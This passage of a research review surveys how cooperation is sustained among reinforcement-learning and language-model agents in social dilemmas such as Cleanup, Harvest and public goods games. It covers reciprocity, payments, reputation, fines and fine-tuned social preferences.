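A player who uses tit-for-tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates first and then copies whatever its partner did last. This is harder in a gridworld, where no single move counts as defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built a version of tit-for-tat for such games. Their agent first learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. For the cooperative policy, both copies learn from the sum of their rewards, and for the selfish one, each learns from its own reward. The agent then follows a fixed rule:

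1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. If its partner takes an action that the cooperative policy would not have chosen, the agent simulates how the game would continue after that action and after the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's average reward is what the partner gained by deviating.
3. It keeps a running total of these gains. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than a chosen multiple of what it gained.
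4. It then goes back to cooperating, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a partner gains 1 by defecting once and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, compared with mutual cooperation. The agent can therefore cancel the gain by defecting for one round in response. If it requires the partner's loss to be at least three times the gain, it needs to defect for two rounds.

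Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the rule in the two-player Coin Game and in a version of the video game Pong where scoring earns 1 point and costs the other player 2. These are the average results in the Coin Game:

| Agent | Reward when playing a copy of itself | Loss from not simply defecting against a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | 58 | −41 |
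| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Defects forever after one deviation | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Tit-for-tat version | 63 | 16 | 33 |

Only the tit-for-tat agent made cooperating the better choice for its partner, as it also did in Pong. The unforgiving agent did no better than a pure defector because it treated every unexpected move as a betrayal. The tit-for-tat agent judges a move by how much the partner gained from it, so it doesn't react when the partner merely takes a different route to its own coin.

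In another test, a selfish agent learned the Coin Game from scratch against a partner with a fixed policy. It learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated and to cooperate with the tit-for-tat agent. This is good evidence that a selfish learner can cooperate without fines or a social reward of its own. However, the tit-for-tat agent had learned how to cooperate from a summed reward, which is a built-in social reward, and it followed a switching rule that the researchers wrote.

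### Is withdrawal a sanction?

Withdrawing cooperation is a sanction because it makes defecting less rewarding. Unlike a fine, it doesn't require the agent to take a separate action that lowers its own reward. The agent may gain at first, since it stops giving up reward to cooperate, but it loses the benefits of cooperation until it forgives its partner.

In a two-player game, withdrawing cooperation punishes only the defector, but in a larger group it also punishes agents that cooperated. In the five-player public goods game, an agent that stops contributing for a round lowers the payoffs of the defector and the three other cooperators by 0.6 each. Those cooperators may mistake the withdrawal for another defection and stop contributing too.

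Withdrawal also gets weaker as the group grows. With thirty players and the same tripled pot, a defector gains 0.9 by keeping its unit for one round, and each agent that withdraws for a round reduces the defector's payoff by only 0.1. At least nine agents would have to withdraw to cancel the gain, which would also reduce the payoffs of everyone still contributing, whereas a fine can take the full 0.9 from the defector alone.

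### Gifts in the orchard

Payments can reach a single agent as precisely as fines can. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten deep Q-learners in Harvest a gifting beam as well as the usual time-out beam. Each use of the gifting beam split 1 point among the agents within range. The researchers tried three ways of funding the gifts:

- The giver loses the point.
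- The giver has a separate budget of 40 points per episode.
- The giver's separate budget grows by 1 point for every two apples it collects.

Agents with either kind of budget went through the same collapse as agents that could not give gifts, from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500. Agents whose gifts were deducted from their own reward had only a brief dip, and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

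Generosity accounted for little of the gifts' benefit. Early in training, agents choose many actions at random, so they sometimes give points away by accident. This can only happen when another agent is in range, and an agent can prevent it by hitting that other agent with the time-out beam. Lupu and Precup think agents therefore learned to aim the beam early, so they could already remove their rivals by the time apples became scarce.

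Agents in all three groups eventually almost stopped giving gifts. When Lupu and Precup disabled both beams in trained groups, every group that had learned greedy harvesting emptied the orchard. Agents whose gifts came out of their own reward became greedy more slowly, which suggests that gifts encouraged some restraint for a while. But the lasting recovery depended on time-outs, so the experiment does not show that gifts can replace sanctions.

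### Predicting what a payment will teach

Plain learners stop giving gifts because any benefit comes too many episodes later for them to credit it to the gift, which is much the same reason they stop imposing fines. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* addresses this by having the giver calculate how its gift will change what the recipient learns.

Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate network that decides how much to pay every other agent, given what the payer sees and what the others have just done. The agents play an episode, and the recipients update their policies using their own rewards plus the payments. They then play another episode with the new policies, and each payer adjusts its payment network using the chain rule from calculus:

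effect of a payment on the payer's return = effect of the payment on the recipient's policy × effect of that policy on the payer's return

The first factor comes from the recipient's learning rule. It is positive if a payment for cleaning makes the recipient more likely to clean after its next update. If more cleaning then brings the payer more apples, the second factor is positive too, and the payer raises the payment. The payer's objective also subtracts the payments, multiplied by an adjustable weight.

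An agent that rewards another therefore has to know, or estimate, how the other learns. In one version, agents estimated each other's policies from observed behaviour, but they still needed to know each other's observations and rewards. It worked in Escape Room games with two or three agents, though it learned more slowly.

In Cleanup, pairs of agents that could reward each other divided the work: one cleaned the river, while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. On both maps, over five runs each, they collected far more apples than plain learners or inequity-averse agents, and came close to a pair trained centrally on their joint reward. This is the clearest case of cooperation with neither fines nor built-in social rewards, since the agents had no time-out beam and no built-in concern for each other. However, it involves only two agents, and the number of apples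 collected does not measure how fairly they shared the gains.

### Who exploits whom?

An agent that rewards others can take advantage of one that gives no rewards in return. When the same researchers paired a reward-giving agent with a plain learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the plain learner cooperated and the reward-giving agent defected. In that game, both players get −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim gets −3. A reward slightly above 1 raises the victim's total to just above −2, which is enough to make it prefer cooperating but leaves it barely better off than under mutual defection.

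In his master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) found exploitation in both directions. He reduced the prize in a two-agent Escape Room to 1.1 points, so that learners who couldn't pay each other did best by staying put and earning 0. When agents could learn to pay each other, one got the other to pull the lever and then stopped paying, but the other kept pulling it at a loss.

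In Cleanup, the two agents together earned more than two plain learners would have, but the payer lost out. The cleaner ended with about +100 points and the payer with −60, for a total of 40, whereas plain learners would have earned about 5 each. Whenever the payer tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cooperating. The payer's loss may be partly due to the weight on payments, because a payer with a weight below 1 treats each point it gives away as a loss of less than one point.

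Chelărescu also let agents refuse payments in the Escape Room. This ended both the exploitation and the cooperation, since neither agent managed to make an offer that the other would keep accepting.

### When the value of rewards changes

An incentive that is large enough now may be too small if rewards grow. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) therefore tie incentives to the difference between agents' rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported reward. The agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent from its own reward.

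Suppose a defector gets 4 and its victim gets 0, and the victim's average is also 0. The victim replies with −4, which transfers 4 from the defector to the victim and leaves them with 0 and 4. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other agent does. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, so is the transfer, and the incentive stays the same.

The researchers multiplied all rewards by a factor that changed during training. In one test it rose steadily from 1 to 5, and in another it shrank to about 2% of its starting value. Agents using the new method kept cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game and a twelve-agent Harvest, though cooperation dipped briefly when a fluctuating factor came close to zero. Learned payments sustained cooperation only in the four-player Coin Game. A method with fixed payments of 1 point, which had done slightly better in Harvest when rewards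 were stable, usually failed to do so.

This cooperation is robust, but it still involves fines. A defector that drops from 4 points to 0 has in effect been fined, and the fine goes to its victim. The exchange can also penalise agents that did nothing wrong, because it responds to any difference in reward. For example, an agent that picks up its own coin for 1 point can be left with 0.1 if its neighbour has averaged 0.1. Altmann and colleagues also acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation.

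### Reputation among strangers

Two agents that never meet again cannot repay each other, but other agents can reward them or refuse to help them based on their reputations. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. It requires a norm, meaning a rule for deciding who deserves a good reputation.

Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a short summary of doctoral research, compared five norms in a population of 500 Q-learners. Random pairs played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each agent saw its own and its partner's reputation. A central system then updated both reputations:

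| Norm | Cooperated with a good partner | Cooperated with a bad partner | Defected on a good partner | Defected on a bad partner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good | cooperation |
| Simple Standing | good | good | bad | good | cooperation |
| Image Score | good | good | bad | bad | defection |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | defection |
| All Bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | defection |

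The two successful norms are the only ones under which an agent can refuse a bad partner and keep a good reputation. Under Image Score, refusing a defector damages an agent's own standing, so each agent has a reason to let others do it, which resembles second-order free-riding. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents also lost standing for every defection, whoever the partner was, and they failed to cooperate when they had reputations but no punishment.

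The two successful norms, Stern Judging and Simple Standing, both had a tipping point. Once enough agents based their decisions on reputation, the rest of the population quickly did the same. Stern Judging needed fewer such agents to reach that point.

A simple calculation shows that when the benefit-to-cost ratio is higher, fewer partners need to act on reputation for cooperation to be worthwhile. Suppose an agent pays 1 to give its partner a benefit of *b*. Under Stern Judging, an agent that defects on a good partner saves 1 now but loses *b* in the next round if its next partner acts on reputation. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worthwhile if 0.9 × *b* × the share of partners who act on reputation is more than 1. That share must be above 56% when the ratio is 2, but only above 14% when it is 8. Chiva Gil tested ratios across this range and found that the learning algorithm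 also affected whether populations reached the tipping point, but did not give a minimum ratio.

In the experiment above, the central system judged the agents. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead had 400 agents learn to rate their four neighbours on a square lattice. Each agent's reputation is a running average of the ratings it receives, between 0 and 1. In the full method, a low reputation also shrinks the reward an agent learns from. In a second version, agents see reputations but learn only from the game's payoffs.

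Mutual cooperation earned 1 and mutual defection 0. In the milder dilemma, a lone defector earned 1.1 and its victim lost 0.1, which amounts to paying 0.1 to give someone else 1.1, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 11. In the harder one, the figures were 1.3 and 0.3, a ratio of about 4.3. These are the shares of agents that cooperated after training:

| Agents | Ratio of 11 | Ratio of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
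| No reputation | 0% | 0% |
| Reputation as information only | 95% | 0% |
| Reputation that also changes rewards | 100% | 98% |

So information alone sustained cooperation when cooperating meant giving up little reward, but not in the harder dilemma. One reason may be that each agent chose a single action for all four neighbours. It could not refuse to cooperate with a defector without also refusing the cooperators around it, whereas Chiva Gil's agents faced one partner at a time.

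The 98% result depends on a built-in social reward that makes agents care about their standing. *Gossip Agents* also relies on one, since each agent's reputation changes its own reward. Agents spread their opinions of each other by averaging them with their neighbours' opinions. In Harvest, this gossip raised the rewards agents earned from the environment and made their harvesting more sustainable, but a fixed rule determined which behaviour deserved a good opinion.

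### Are the two remedies necessary?

Agents can sometimes cooperate without fines or built-in social rewards. Pairs of selfish learners cooperated in Cleanup through payments, and large populations cooperated in simple games through reputation. Reputation still involves a sanction, because agents withhold cooperation from those in bad standing. The payments in Cleanup come closer to avoiding sanctions, because they could only increase the recipient's reward.

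Each mechanism needs something else in place of fines. Reciprocity needs partners that meet repeatedly, or a game long enough for one to respond to the other. Payments need a way for agents to transfer reward, and a payer that can predict how the recipient will learn. Reputation needs shared information and a norm that lets agents refuse defectors without losing their own good standing. None of these studies sustained a commons shared by many learners with these mechanisms alone. The Harvest experiments all kept the time-out beam, and the two newest also changed the rewards agents learned from.

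## Do the findings hold for language-model agents?

The gridworld agents learned their game from scratch, and their behavior changed only when rewards altered their weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output. Before a language model plays, its developers have already trained it to predict human text, which contains plenty about fines, free-riders and fair shares, and have often trained it further by reinforcement learning on other tasks. Its weights usually stay fixed during a game. A researcher gives it a prompt containing the rules and a record of play so far, and the model replies with a move.

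A fine therefore works differently on such an agent than on a Q-learner, because losing 50 points doesn't in itself make any action less likely. The fine can change the model's behavior only if the loss appears in the text the model reads, and the model infers what the loss was for and treats its score as worth protecting. In principle, punishment could work much faster this way, because a model that reads that others may fine free-riders could start contributing before anyone has fined it, as Fehr and Gächter's subjects did.

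### Choosing a group with sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among that group's members. In the sanctioning group, agents could then spend up to 20 more tokens on each other, and each token spent either gave its target 1 token or took away 3. The agents could not talk, but they could see everyone's contributions and the sanctions that followed from the last five rounds.

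Each agent ends a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 40 if nobody contributes. The last five rows are reasoning models, which developers have trained to work through a problem at length before answering:

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
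| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

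Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to free-ride. This fits o1-mini best. Its agents gradually left the sanctioning group and eventually contributed nothing, and one explained that its best strategy without sanctions was to free-ride. The o1-preview agents switched between cooperating and defecting.

The pattern is less uniform than the paper's title suggests. At low and medium effort, o3-mini rarely free-rode and mostly contributed about 10 tokens whatever the others did. Its average contribution also rose with reasoning effort, the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning itself undermined cooperation. However, o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini were each run only once, while the other models were run five times. The reasoning and non-reasoning models also differ in many other ways, such as who trained them and on what data.

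Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people in the experiment on which this game is based punished 1.66 times for every reward. The choice affects the group's earnings, because a reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so GPT-4o's contributions should have brought each agent about 48.2 tokens per round, and each earned almost exactly that. By the same calculation, o3-mini at high effort should have earned 47.5, but it earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Contributions rose but the group ended up poorer, as happened to Ostrom's subjects when they could fine each other but not talk.

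The experiment doesn't show whether sanctions made agents contribute more, because the agents chose their own group, and a model inclined to contribute may also be inclined to join a group with sanctions. Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with sanctions almost every time, so there are hardly any rounds without sanctions for comparison.

### The same game with and without fines

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, made that comparison. This is a working draft by an independent researcher who tested one family of models, Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The rules were those of Herrmann and colleagues. In people, fines raised the average contribution in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. In the models, they lowered it slightly at every size:

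| Model size (billions of weights) | Final contribution without fines | Final contribution with fines | Extra fines per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

The comparison with people is a little unfair. Contributions are capped at 20 tokens, so none of these models could have raised theirs by twelve. Much of the effect of fines on people comes from preventing a decline in contributions, which was about 0.9 tokens per round in the data Teo used. Without fines, the models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose. Still, none of the models contributed more, although all of them had room to.

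Part of the reason fines didn't raise contributions is that they often fell on the wrong agents. The last column shows how the fines an agent received changed with its own contribution, and a positive number means that more generous agents were fined more. Three of the six models showed this antisocial pattern. The agents don't seem to have been taking revenge, since those that had just been fined were no more likely to fine others in the next round. In the models with 1.5 and 14 billion weights, the pattern appeared in the first round, before anyone had been fined. But the largest model fined low contributors more, as most people do, and its contributions didn't rise either.

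The prompts may explain more of these results. Teo says the draft reproduces every prompt the agents received, and none of the prompts for choosing a contribution mentions fines. If agents got the same prompts in the games with fines, they chose their contributions without being told that anyone might fine them, and could have noticed a fine only as lower earnings in the record. The program that read the models' replies also treated any fine it could not interpret as zero, which would have cancelled some of the fines. The results may therefore reflect how the experiment presented the fines more than how the models would respond to a fine they understood.

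Some evidence also suggests that these models don't adjust much to what happens during the game. When Teo told the largest model what the others would contribute, it gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, much like people who cooperate if others do. But over ten rounds, its contributions hardly responded to how the game was going. Even when the prompt announced the final round, it contributed its usual amount in all but one setting, so it could easily ignore a fine as well.

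Language models might also react to the word "punishment" rather than to the loss of tokens. Teo tested this in four of the models by calling the fines "deductions", "fees", "points" or "punishment" while keeping the payoffs the same. (The table above gives the results for "deductions".) No label produced the highest contributions in all four models. In the 14-billion-weight model, the final contribution was 10.70 tokens under "punishment" and only 5.92 under "points". In the 7-billion-weight model, it was 16.03 under "fees", slightly more than without fines and the only gain in any of these comparisons. Teo concludes that the cost of the fines, not their name, reduced contributions. That seems too strong, because changing the label sometimes made a bigger difference than adding the fines. The safer conclusion is that fines brought no reliable gain in Qwen 2.5.

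### A society with its strategies written in

Punishment did support cooperation in a simulation by Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*. Eight agents, all played by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, ate in groups of four and split the bill equally. Each could order a budget meal or a more expensive one, most of which the others would pay for. The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies, taken from a mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson:

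| Strategy | Meal | Whom it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-going cooperator | always budget | nobody |
| Cooperator-punisher | always budget | defectors |
| Moralist | always budget | defectors, and anyone who fails to punish |
| Reluctant cooperator | expensive until punished, then always budget | nobody |

After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen other agent and copied that agent's strategy with probability

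1 / (1 + e^−(other's payoff − own payoff)).

If the other agent is 3 points ahead, the chance of copying it is about 95%. If they are level, it is 50%.

The researchers did six runs of ten meals each. In four runs, they set the fine at three or six times what it cost the punisher, and the two punishing strategies replaced the reluctant cooperators. In the other two, Llama chose the sizes of the fines, and the reluctant cooperators took over.

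The assigned strategies account for nearly all of the success. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report that the model followed its strategy correctly every time, so no agent had to work out whether punishing was worthwhile or whether a fine was a reason to change. The reluctant cooperators reformed after one punishment because their instructions told them to, and no strategy called for defecting regardless of punishment. Agents then switched strategies according to a formula. The runs mostly show that a language model can act out a theory in which punishment works. The model's own judgement mattered in the two runs where it set the fines, and it seems to have set them too low. Two runs are very little evidence, but they are the only ones that bear on what the model would do if left to itself.

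### Current models in Cleanup and Harvest

*OpenSocialJax*, published by Guo and colleagues in October 2026, tested newer models than the experiments above. The models were GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. Each team consisted of five copies of one model and played five trials on the same map, each lasting up to 400 steps. An agent could write notes for itself and carry a short list of lessons into the next trial. Its prompt told it that only its own apples counted.

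In OpenCleanup, agents had to discover which pairs of tools clean which kinds of waste, and they could not hit each other. Most teams did much better in the second trial, once they knew some of the tools, but fewer agents then did most of the cleaning. This division of labour worked for teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, which kept clearing large amounts of waste and maintained their returns. In teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, total cleaning and returns both fell. The agents' notes show how this happened; one GPT-6-Luna agent, for example, wrote that it had eaten 39 apples without going near the river and planned to rely on the others again.

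OpenHarvest had a time-out beam that sent its target back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps, without taking points from either agent. The agents were also told plainly in the prompt that a patch eaten bare never grows back. Every team still stripped its orchard. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard going much longer than the others and earned an average of 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the rest. After the first trial, one of its agents resolved never to take the last three apples of a patch. From the third trial on, nearly all of them had concluded that restraint didn't benefit them, because others took whatever they left. Guo and colleagues found the same fear among trained learners in Harvest, but here the agents wrote it in their notes.

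Time-outs stopped Perolat and colleagues' Q-learners from depleting the orchard, but only after the agents had spent more than a thousand episodes learning to use the beam, whereas the language models had five trials. In a mixed team, Claude's agent hit agent E, which was stripping the most patches, and noted afterwards, "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." Two hits freeze a rival for only 24 of 400 steps. Guo and colleagues don't report how often agents used the beam, so it is hard to tell whether the models punished too little or the time-outs were too short to work however often they were used.

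The mixed teams had one agent from each of five models. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, but Claude's agent earned far less than it did among copies of itself. In OpenHarvest, Claude's agent soon stopped leaving apples unpicked and earned about as much as the others. One agent can keep the river clean for the whole team, but it can't preserve the orchard alone because the other four can eat the apples it leaves.

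These results don't fit a simple rule that reasoning makes models selfish. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Guo and colleagues ran with reasoning switched off, was among the worst free-riders in the mixed team. But each model played only three maps per game, and the models differ in too many other ways, so these results can't establish what effect reasoning has.

Cooperation is much easier for language models when nobody can defect. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a program that controlled all ten agents in Cleanup, then revised it three times after seeing how well it did. Gemini's programs earned 1.79 points per step when it saw only the average reward, and 2.75 when it also saw measures such as equality and sustainability, though results varied a lot between runs. Claude's rose from 1.14 to 1.37. The measures helped even though the prompt contained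 no instruction to be fair. A low reward can mean either too few cleaners or too many, and low equality suggests that too many agents are cleaning while a few eat. The fairness measures gave a planner useful information, rather than giving selfish agents a reason to clean.

### Giving a language model a social preference

The easiest substitute for an intrinsic reward is a sentence in the prompt. Guo and colleagues told some GPT-6-Luna agents that they cared about the whole group and others that they cared only about their own score. In both games, teams made up entirely of caring agents earned more per agent than teams made up entirely of selfish ones. But in OpenHarvest, a selfish agent earned more than a caring one would have in its place, no matter how many of the others were caring.

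In OpenCleanup, a lone caring agent among selfish ones did better than a selfish agent in an all-selfish team, because apples grow only if somebody cleans. Claude's cleaning in the mixed team may therefore not have been generous, since cleaning could have been its best selfish choice if the others weren't going to clean enough.

Instructions of this kind do not always work. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. The models often failed to act on that context, particularly when the moral choice meant giving something up.

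Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, puts the preference into the weights instead. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned a language model with the kind of intrinsic reward they had given their Q-learners. The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against either a tit-for-tat player or a second language model training at the same time, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights according to a moral reward. In one version the reward depended on the action itself, as with the rule-following Q-learners, and in a utilitarian version it depended on the consequences for both players. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the players' combined payoff is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one defects and 2 if both do, so a model that learns from the total does better by cooperating whatever its partner does. During this training, the model is in much the same position as a gridworld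 learner. Afterwards its weights are fixed again, and the preference has to carry over to whatever game it plays next.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used a simpler method with GPT-4o. It calculated the best choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves after the other, using one formula for a selfish player and another for a morally motivated player. It then trained the model to imitate those choices, without any reward, in the hope that the model would also pick up the preferences behind them.

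It is still uncertain whether such training carries over to other games. Tennant and colleagues' model applied its moral principles in other, similar games. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that this does not prove the model learned anything general, because those games were too much like the training game and the training was too long. It adds that both fine-tuning methods shape only the final choice, not the reasoning behind it.

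The payoffs of the classic games support the first objection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt as Leibo and colleagues set them out, cooperating gives the two players a higher total than defecting, whatever the other player does. A model that had only learned a habit of cooperating would therefore act like a utilitarian in all three. A river that needs only one cleaner would be a better test. If its partner was already cleaning, a utilitarian agent would eat apples, because a second cleaner adds nothing, while an agent with only the habit would still clean.
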